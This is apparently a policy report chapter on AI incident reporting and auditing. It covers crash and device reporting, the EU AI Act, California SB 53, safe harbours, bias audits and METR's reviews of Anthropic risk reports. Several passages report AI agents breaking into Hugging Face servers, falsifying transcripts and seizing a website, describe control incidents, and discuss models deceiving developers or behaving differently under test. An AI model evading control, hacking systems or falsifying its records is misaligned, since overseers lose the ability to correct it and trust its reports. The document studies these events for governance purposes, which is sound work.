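Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used the AI Incident Database to study what companies do once a system is in use. They started with 1,365 records, selected incidents between 2020 and 2026, and removed scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and copyright disputes, which left 480. They checked each one against provisions of the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law and NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk.

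Internal monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or people bringing lawsuits revealed the other 456. Mumtaz and colleagues found no evidence of a formal report for 82.9% of the incidents that they thought fell under the EU's duty to report serious incidents.

These figures describe only what published accounts mention. Mumtaz and colleagues used software to search the accounts for keywords, treating "recall" or "shutdown", for example, as a sign that a company had withdrawn a system. They have not yet compared the results with experts' judgements. The software could easily count an article about a company refusing to shut something down as evidence of a shutdown.

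News coverage that doesn't mention a report to a regulator is also weak evidence that the company failed to make one. Suppose companies reported every incident to a regulator, and journalists mentioned the report 17% of the time. About 83% of cases would show no sign of reporting, the same as if companies reported half the incidents and journalists mentioned a third of those reports. Regulators often keep reports confidential, so the first possibility can't be ruled out. The EU's reporting duty also did not formally apply before August 2026 and does not cover incidents outside the EU, so most of the cases with no sign of reporting could not have breached it. Mumtaz and colleagues distinguish missing evidence from a legal finding, although they describe some of the missing evidence as "non-compliant".

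The 5% figure may understate how often companies detect their own incidents. Imagine 1,000 incidents, of which companies detect 800 and outsiders detect 200. If 1% of the first group and 76% of the second become public, a database will contain 8 internal detections and 152 external ones. Its internal share will be 5%, even though companies detected 80% of the incidents. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the actual database probably misses incidents that companies find and fix quietly. The figure still shows that outsiders bring most publicly known failures to light.

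Mumtaz and colleagues put most weight on comparing internally detected incidents with the others. They classed 87.5% of the first group as at least partly compliant with the EU's monitoring rule, against 5.3% of the second. They warn that 24 cases is a small group and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways. A more basic problem is that the software treated how an incident came to light as one sign of monitoring, so incidents found by internal monitoring were very likely to count as monitored. The comparison is therefore partly circular and can't show how much monitoring helps.

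Research presented at the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society found that responses to AI incidents seldom reach remedy or reform. Mumtaz and colleagues did find some form of recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% of their cases, mostly in reaction to events. But a company can withdraw a product without compensating anyone or changing how it builds the next one.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

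The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began requiring companies to report crashes of automated cars in June 2021, three years after the Uber crash in Tempe. Companies had to report the more serious crashes within a day of learning about them. The order covered driverless cars and ordinary cars whose driver-assistance system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so companies still had to report a crash if the system switched itself off just before impact.

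In June 2022 NHTSA published roughly the first ten months of data on crashes involving driver assistance, which covered 392 crashes, 273 involving Teslas and 90 involving Hondas. Before reporting was compulsory, nobody outside the companies could have produced such a list. The list gave investigators cases to examine and let them look for patterns across crashes that might each have seemed like bad luck.

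NHTSA warned against comparing manufacturers because the data did not include how many miles people had driven with each system switched on. The data therefore did not show that Teslas were three times as dangerous as Hondas. Teslas also send crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers might learn of a crash only if a customer complained, so a company can look worse because it monitors its products more closely.

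Even Tesla missed many crashes involving its Autopilot system. When NHTSA closed a long investigation of Autopilot in 2024, it noted that Tesla mostly received data on crashes in which an airbag or similar device had deployed. Only about 18% of crashes reported to US police involve an airbag deployment. A duty to report known crashes doesn't capture those a company can't detect, and it may discourage the company from looking for them. In 2025 NHTSA relaxed its reporting order, giving companies five days to report instead of one and exempting some minor crashes.

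### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran her over before stopping. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over to the kerb, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet.

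Cruise reported the crash on time, but its first written reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. Regulators most needed to know about the dragging because any Cruise car might try to pull over with a person beneath it, whereas the first impact was largely another driver's fault and might have been unavoidable. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles to change the software.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met NHTSA the next day. In meetings with officials, Cruise staff played a video of the crash and hoped officials would see for themselves what had happened, but connection problems sometimes interrupted the video and nobody pointed out what it showed. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators more than a plan to deceive.

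California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars three weeks after the crash. In 2024 the company agreed to pay $112,500 to the state's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000 and admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. These penalties total about $2.1 million, a tiny fraction of what General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permit hurt Cruise far more, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

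The Cruise case is a good argument for compulsory reporting, because the company had a duty to report completely and several agencies could punish the omission. It also shows the risk of relying on reports alone, since officials could establish what Cruise had left out because a camera had recorded it. A regulator who receives a summary of an AI agent's behaviour needs a similar way to check it, such as access to the logs.

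### Device reports and the Food and Drug Administration

Compulsory reporting has a longer history for medical devices. Manufacturers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a death or serious injury that their device may have caused, normally within 30 days of learning of it. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again, so reporting near misses is already compulsory in this field.

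In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Boris Babic and colleagues examined the FDA's reports on roughly 950 devices with AI functions that reached the market between 2010 and 2023. Nearly all the reports concerned a handful of products. The scarcity of reports on the rest is weak evidence that they were safe, because the FDA's form suits failures such as a pump stopping or a lead breaking, but has no good place to record that a model has become less accurate because the hospital's patients have changed. A doctor who sees one wrong result may also attribute it to the model's ordinary error rate and not report it. Babic and colleagues concluded that the system is inadequate for judging the safety of AI devices.

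Outsiders also cannot learn from reports they cannot see. Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that the FDA had let some manufacturers send reports to a separate database that the public could not search. For surgical staplers, the public database contained 84 reports of injury or malfunction for 2016, while the hidden one contained nearly 10,000. A surgeon who checked the public database would have greatly underestimated the number of reported problems. The FDA ended the practice and released the old data in 2019.

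### What the new AI laws require

The EU AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those the Act classes as posing systemic risk. They must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants or a safety component in a medical device.

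A serious incident leads, directly or indirectly, to much the same kinds of harm as the OECD lists, but the thresholds are higher. Harm to health, property or the environment must be serious, and disruption of critical infrastructure must be serious and irreversible. A breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights also counts.

It is unclear whether *Article 73* of the EU AI Act is in force. Its start date is 2 August 2026, but the European Union amended the Act in 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Under the Act's amended *Article 113*, the rules that define a high-risk system now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article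 73 therefore seems to apply formally but to have no high-risk systems to cover until those rules start.

If a type of system was on the European Union market before those dates, providers will be able to keep selling it afterwards without new obligations, as long as its design does not change significantly. An unchanged recruitment tool from 2026 could therefore stay outside the reporting duty for years.

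California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require death or bodily injury, either after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or after a developer loses control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

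New York's RAISE Act is similar but has a shorter deadline. Illinois legislators have also taken up the subject in SB 315, so a developer may eventually have to apply several states' definitions to one event.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for a first report under the EU's code of practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Duty since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
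| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market regulator, or the AI Office for some systems | No practical effect until December 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police | In force |
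| New York RAISE Act | Safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Starts in January 2027 |

These deadlines start only when a company learns of an incident or recognises it as one, so they do more to reduce the delay after detection than the delay before it. Under Article 73, a provider may send an incomplete first report and complete it later. This is a sensible way to deal with a company that wants to finish investigating before it tells anyone, as OpenAI did with the Medicare portal. The provider must also tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause.

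*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025) includes a standard form for reporting serious incidents. Officials want to align the form with the OECD's common criteria. If they succeed, official reports and press-based records might one day be comparable.

### The Hugging Face incident under each law

Most of the laws in the table did not cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, although one would expect a reporting law for advanced AI to do so.

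*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that California officials considered the incident below the state's reporting threshold. That seems a fair reading of SB 53. Nobody died or was injured, and there was no sign of damage approaching $1 billion. The deception clause is the only one that arguably applies, since agents falsified parts of some transcripts, but a prosecutor would also have to show that this materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

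New York's law was not yet in force, and because its definition is like California's, it would probably have led to the same result. Article 73 would not have applied either, even if it had taken effect on its original schedule, because it covers uses such as screening job applicants or controlling medical devices, and an agent taking a hacking test is not such a use.

That leaves Article 55. GovAI confirms that OpenAI notified the EU authorities, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The case for reporting is strong under the EU's code of practice, which calls for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. It is less clear under the Act itself, because a break-in is not on the list of serious harms, so someone has to argue that it damaged property or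 violated rights.

Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. One difficulty is that much EU product law applies to things a company places on the market, and OpenAI never planned to release the research model responsible for most of the attack. But a rule that began only at release would not cover the period when the developer has removed the safeguards and knows least about the model.

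Uncertainty over which incidents a company must report has already caused trouble. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) describes an event in May in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website. The Commission had received an incident report about it. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, named after RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI may have had a defensible reason for treating the two incidents differently, but a regulator can't easily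 tell whether it did when the company makes that judgement alone.

The AI Office has since taken its first enforcement step, originally reported in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

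The fines make the AI Office a much stronger forum, in Bovens's sense, than METR could be. For AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the European Union has also given the office power to copy records, question staff and order the company to keep evidence. Its inspectors can enter only premises within the EU, but the engineers who ran the July tests may well have worked elsewhere. No published decision yet shows how the office will use these powers.

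### Control incidents and voluntary reporting in the United States

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, gives the broadest definition. It sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, covering five stages from preparing for an incident to reporting it. The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

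A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits, even if those actions affect nobody outside. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

In a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem, whereas a cybersecurity incident is usually understood as one that targets a computer system. The AI system might make an unauthorised payment or move a robot arm without hacking anything. The agencies exclude actions that an attacker instructed, for example by planting commands in a web page the agent reads. Those actions can be just as harmful, but they need a different remedy.

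The Hugging Face attack was clearly a control incident by this definition. The alert of 27 June about the agents' message board was at least a near miss and probably a control incident. If OpenAI had been required to report it at the time, an outsider might have asked, more than a week before agents began breaking into Hugging Face, why the test was still running.

In its own announcement, the NSA describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts", which seems narrower than the joint definition. A company that didn't want to report an incident could cite that phrase. The agencies have also left a severity scale for future work. Without one, it is hard to separate trivial lapses from serious ones, and a developer may have thousands to sort through.

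Several of the practices address what went wrong in the summer. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to confine communication between agents to intended channels, state the limits of a task in the agent's instructions, and let agents reach only approved addresses. They also advise giving outsiders a way to report incidents. Johnson adds that the agencies warn against relying only on other AI systems as monitors and want executives more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

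The government has been less clear about whether a company may decline. A week after the White House's Super Intelligence Force called notification "not optional", the three agencies published "Notify Government" as one of ten voluntary practices. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) includes information sharing and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users among the subjects for future work. It summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people, held before most of the year's incidents became public.

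Other agencies can compel disclosure under older powers. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had demanded documents from both companies, reportedly about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Because subpoenas are compulsory, the FTC may learn things that no reporting law would have revealed. But its purpose is to investigate possible unfair or deceptive practices towards consumers, not to explain why an agent broke into a server.

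### Should a candid report be safe?

A frank incident report can help other developers, but a company's lawyers will know that the FTC or a company suing for damages could subpoena it and use it as evidence. The main dispute about incident reporting is whether the law should protect such reports. Some people want a safe harbour, a legal rule that bars or limits the use of a prompt and honest report against the company that made it. Others think this would let negligent companies escape liability by filing a report.

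Suppose a company expects an honest report to cost it $2 million in fines and claims. If it stays silent, it has a one in ten chance of being found out, which would cost it $10 million. Silence then has an expected cost of $1 million, so a company that cared only about money would stay silent. A safe harbour could change that decision by cutting the cost of reporting to, say, $500,000. Heavier penalties for concealment could also change it, since raising the cost of discovery to $25 million would raise the expected cost of silence to $2.5 million. So could better detection, since a three in ten chance of losing $10 million has an expected cost of $3 million. The case for a safe harbour is therefore strongest where detection is poor and heavy penalties are unrealistic.

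Aviation is the usual model for incident reporting. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain ridge, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same ridge after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over collecting reports. NASA cannot punish pilots, and it removes names before passing the information on. A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension even if the FAA learns of it in another way. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents,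 and it does not apply to pilots with a recent violation on record.

These exceptions address much of the worry about negligence. A similar rule for AI could exclude cases in which someone was seriously harmed or managers had ignored an earlier warning. It could also protect the report but not the facts in it. Congress did roughly this in a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Under that law, nobody can use a company's report as evidence in court, but a plaintiff can still obtain the original logs. An injured person would lose a convenient summary but could still prove the case.

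The comparison with aviation is weaker in other respects. NASA's programme mainly protects individual pilots, who have a strong personal reason to avoid crashes because they could die in one. An AI developer is a company that may gain from taking a risk that could harm other people. NASA can also hide one pilot among many thousands, whereas an anonymous report about an advanced model that broke into 41 servers would be easy to trace, since only a few companies could have written it. The large number of reports NASA receives shows that pilots are willing to use the system, but does not by itself show how many accidents it has prevented.

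GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours as part of a wider set of reforms. It would also make companies report near misses and incidents that occur in training, testing and internal use. Both changes would have covered the events that California's law missed. Independent investigators would handle serious cases, and developers would have to preserve specified data, which should prevent a repeat of the review in which METR could not run the main model. GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Hugging Face announced its break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible, so it would not have known which developer to contact even if a perfect channel for complaints had existed. Developers would also have to plan repairs, regulators would check that they had made them, and other companies would be told the lessons.

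The safe harbour looks most promising for near misses, because nobody has been seriously hurt, so no victim loses evidence, and because companies can most easily keep these events quiet. It should apply only if the report is complete. Cruise would not have qualified, because its staff knew about the dragging and left it out. When people have been harmed, a safe harbour is much harder to justify, and a heavy penalty for concealment seems fairer than a reward for candour.

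A safe harbour is hardest to apply when the report itself reveals negligence. If OpenAI had reported the 27 June alert under a safe harbour and then let the test continue, the protection should not have covered what happened in July. A regulator would have to make that limit clear in advance, or companies might file reports mainly to protect themselves. But if companies lose protection whenever a reported problem gets worse, a cautious lawyer may again advise them to say nothing. A pilot scheme would show how companies respond to those terms, provided the regulator could also inspect a sample of logs to see what they had not reported.

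## Audit studies: what audits find and what follows

A regulator who reads a sample of a company's logs to see what it failed to report is carrying out a small audit. An audit can take place before anyone uses the system, whereas incident reports come only after something goes wrong. The effects of an audit are also easier to study, because a researcher can measure again later. The two best studies of these effects concern face-analysis software and factory pollution.

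### The steps of an audit

Suppose an employer uses a program to score job applications and asks an auditor to check it for sex bias. A complete audit has seven steps:

1. Scope: they agree what to examine, which could be the program alone or also the recruiters who act on its scores.
2. Criteria: they decide what would count as a failure, such as women advancing at less than four-fifths of the men's rate.
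3. Access: the employer hands over past applications and scores, or lets the auditor run the program.
4. Tests: the auditor compares the rates and looks for causes, perhaps by submitting the same application under a man's name and a woman's.
5. Report: the auditor writes down what the tests found and what they could not cover.
6. Correction: the employer repairs the program, stops using it, or explains why it will do neither.
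7. Follow-up: the auditor repeats the tests on the repaired program.

Choosing the criteria before seeing the results matters, because an auditor who chooses them afterward can usually find one that the program passes. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) mentions a related worry called "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors pick the data or model version that gives the most flattering figures.

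An audit's scope also matters, because a scoring program can treat men and women alike while the recruiters who see its scores overrule it mainly for women. *Code & conduct* (2024), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, recommends that auditors also examine a company's procedures and how a system changes the behaviour of the people using it. It adds that developers do not necessarily act on what an audit finds, so an audit can change nothing for the people affected.

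### Auditors inside and outside the company

The best-known method for a company to audit its own products comes from *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues, most of whom then worked at Google. The auditors start by comparing the purpose of a planned product with the company's stated principles and asking whom it could harm. They then interview staff to learn who is responsible for each part, and collect the documents that ought to exist, such as a description of the training data. Next, they try to make the system fail and rank the risks by likelihood and severity. Finally, they agree on repairs with the product team or advise against a launch.

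Everything goes into a "design history file", an idea borrowed from medical device makers. The file shows which dangers the company knew about and when.

Internal auditors can examine training data and unreleased versions of a system and talk to the engineers, without being blocked by trade secrets. They can also catch a fault before it hurts anyone. But the company pays their salaries, a manager can overrule them, and the public may never learn what they found. Raji and colleagues recognised that internal auditors may share their employer's blind spots, and offered their method as an addition to outside scrutiny.

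According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, independent auditors tend to produce better evaluations than internal teams but have serious difficulty getting data, and there is no agreed definition of an independent auditor. Many outside auditors work under contract to the company they examine. The institute calls this a second-party audit and cites a civil rights audit that Meta commissioned of its own platform in 2020. Other outside auditors work without the developer's permission, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they used a hospital's records to study the health-care tool.

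An outside audit can also improve the internal one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's July search found break-ins at three organisations but missed some records of cybersecurity tests with internet access. Staff noticed the missed records in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them, from January.

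Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. Anthropic had to rely on its own model to read records of its own models, but it might never have looked again if it hadn't needed to prepare the files for someone else.

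### What a clean result leaves open

Serious failures may be too rare for an audit to catch. Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 independent tests and none fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 3,000 times. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

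If people use the system a million times a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 failures a day. This is an upper limit, not a prediction, and the audit results are also consistent with zero failures. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the auditor would need about three million clean tests.

A system can also pass an audit and still fail many people. If a million people each use a system once a day and it fails once in 10,000 uses, it will fail about 100 of them a day, yet an audit of 3,000 tests has a 74% chance of finding no failures.

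Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the tests are independent. If the auditor wrote 30 scenarios and made 100 small variations of each, the variations of a scenario may well pass or fail together. If they do, the audit is closer to 30 tests than 3,000, and the upper bound rises to about 9.5%. The calculation also assumes the tests resemble real use, but a model that can recognise a test may behave differently when it is being tested.

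Monitoring after release avoids much of this problem, because every real use is another test. If staff check a random 1% of the million daily uses, they see 10,000 a day. With one failure in 10,000 uses, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one on the first day and 99.9% within a week, provided they recognise the failures they see. But by then the system may have failed several hundred people. An audit before release is therefore the right place to look for common failures and for any failure too serious to happen even once, while monitoring is needed to find the rest.

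Someone also has to check that the monitoring works. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. The gap affected the company's assessment of known chemical and biological threats.

### Naming the companies: Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (sold as Face++) that classify the person in a photograph as male or female. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru did not need the companies' cooperation, because anyone could submit photographs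 and see the results.

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Same group, August 2018 | All faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
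| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Their software might have improved anyway, as most software of this kind was improving, so the follow-up audit added Amazon and Kairos to test that explanation. In August 2018, the two added companies' error rates on darker-skinned women were about as high as the named companies' had been in the first audit, which suggests that the industry as a whole had not been fixing the problem.

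This is decent evidence that public naming made a difference, though weaker than it looks. Raji and Buolamwini tested Amazon and Kairos only once, so those two might also have improved from an even worse starting point. Five companies is a very small sample, and nobody chose at random which to name. The second audit also used the same photographs as the first, so a company could have improved on those photographs without improving as much on other faces.

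The results for Amazon and Kairos also suggest that an audit of one company cannot be relied on to improve its competitors. *Gender Shades* had been public for about six months, and any seller of face analysis could have checked its own product for the fault it described. Apparently these two either did not look or did not fix what they found.

*Auditing AI* (Sandvig, Aidinoff and colleagues, 2026) highlights several other audits that led to changes in government policy or corporate practice. These successes show that audits sometimes work, but not how often, because nobody has compiled a similar list of the audits that companies ignored.

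### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The strongest evidence on auditing concerns industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, not AI. Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), randomly assigning about half of 473 factories to it for two years. Auditors were assigned to these factories at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

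Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Suspiciously many reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the problem was evidently their incentives rather than their competence.

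The factories also cut emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which would move a typical factory from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Truthful audits therefore reduced pollution as well as giving the regulator better information. Because the assignment was random, other differences between the factories are unlikely to explain the drop.

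Duflo and colleagues changed several things together, so the main comparison can't show how much of the effect was due to the random allocation, the central fund or the repeat measurements. Applying the results to AI also takes care. An inspector can compare a probe reading from a chimney with a legal limit, and Gujarat's regulator could close a factory. Few AI audits have a measurement that clear, and few are backed by a regulator with that kind of power. It seems reasonable to expect AI auditors to respond to the same commercial pressure, but it is harder to predict whether developers would respond as the factories did.

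### New York's compulsory bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is an early test of compulsory AI audits. Employers may use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit on their websites and tell candidates that they use the tool.

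The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of the women who apply and 50% of the men, the women's impact ratio is 30/50 = 0.6. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though only as a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

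The impact ratio can also be misleading. If a tool gives each applicant a score, the auditor reports how many people in each group scored above the median, which may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and those are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

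Missing data causes a similar problem. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, which gives a healthy ratio of 0.9. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex, and 20 of them advance. If all of those applicants were women, the women's ratio would be 0.65. If all were men, the men would be the worse-off group, at 0.78. The truth is probably between these extremes, but the published 0.9 doesn't show the range. Gerchick and colleagues found that the ratios for tools in real audits could often fall below 0.8 after accounting for applicants with missing data.

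In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. A missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their tools fall under it. An employer with no report might use no automated tool, might have decided that its tool doesn't count, or might be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

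That discretion also makes the published results hard to interpret. Gerchick and colleagues note that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the reports Wright's team collected were above 0.8. Hiring tools in New York may be that fair, but an employer that gets a bad result has a strong incentive to drop the tool or decide that the law does not cover it, and either choice lets it avoid publishing the result.

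Gerchick and colleagues made the most complete collection, with 44 reports covering 116 audits published up to early November 2024. This took them hundreds of hours because, to their knowledge, the city kept no public register, and employers posted the reports in many different places. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. By an industry estimate, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law may not cover much of it. Some employers or auditors posted new reports over the previous year's at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers had properly saved it. Without the old reports, outsiders can't check whether a tool has improved.

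The Ada Lovelace Institute and the American research group Data & Society interviewed 17 practitioners and experts about the law. Auditors said they had trouble getting the data they needed and were unsure of their role. The institute concluded that the law "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer. It partly blamed the law's assumption that publishing results would be enough. A job applicant who reads that a tool has a ratio of 0.6 can do little except apply elsewhere. However, the law did give auditors a standard test, and auditors said the law had prompted some companies to adopt wider safeguards. Auditors have an interest in making that claim, but it is plausible.

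Enforcement was weak as well. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller reviewed the work of the city department responsible. The department had looked at 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mostly on complaints and had received two in about two years. This is not surprising, since applicants who never learn that a program scored them don't know to complain. Fines start at $500 and reach $1,500 for later violations. They could add up if the city imposed them daily, but a large employer that expects no inspection has little reason to worry about them.

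New York's law has most of the features that Duflo and colleagues changed in Gujarat. The employer chooses and pays the auditor, nobody routinely repeats the measurements, and a poor result carries no direct penalty. The law's failure is therefore good evidence against this design but only weak evidence against compulsory AI audits in general.

### METR and Anthropic's risk reports

In audits of the most advanced models, the auditor often has to judge an argument instead of a selection rate. Anthropic publishes risk reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. The August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, on eight claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the company would probably limit the harm from certain kinds of misbehaviour. According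 to ai.rud.is, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's opinion in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". That reassurance about the level of risk is temporary, because Anthropic is working to make its models more capable.

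They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Suppose a reader starts out 70% sure that the risk is low, and the company's methods would return a verdict of "low" 95% of the time if the risk was low and 80% of the time if it was not. After hearing "low", the reader should be only about 73% sure. The verdict adds little because the methods would usually return "low" either way, however carefully someone applied them.

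Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. The internal version also contained examples, missing from the public one, that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had previously agreed with a conclusion while doubting the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on whether its models could automate research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much. It would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including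 its own tests. Anthropic prepared a revised version in response, so this audit at least reached the correction step.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed with it mainly about how far to trust tests when a model may know it is being tested.

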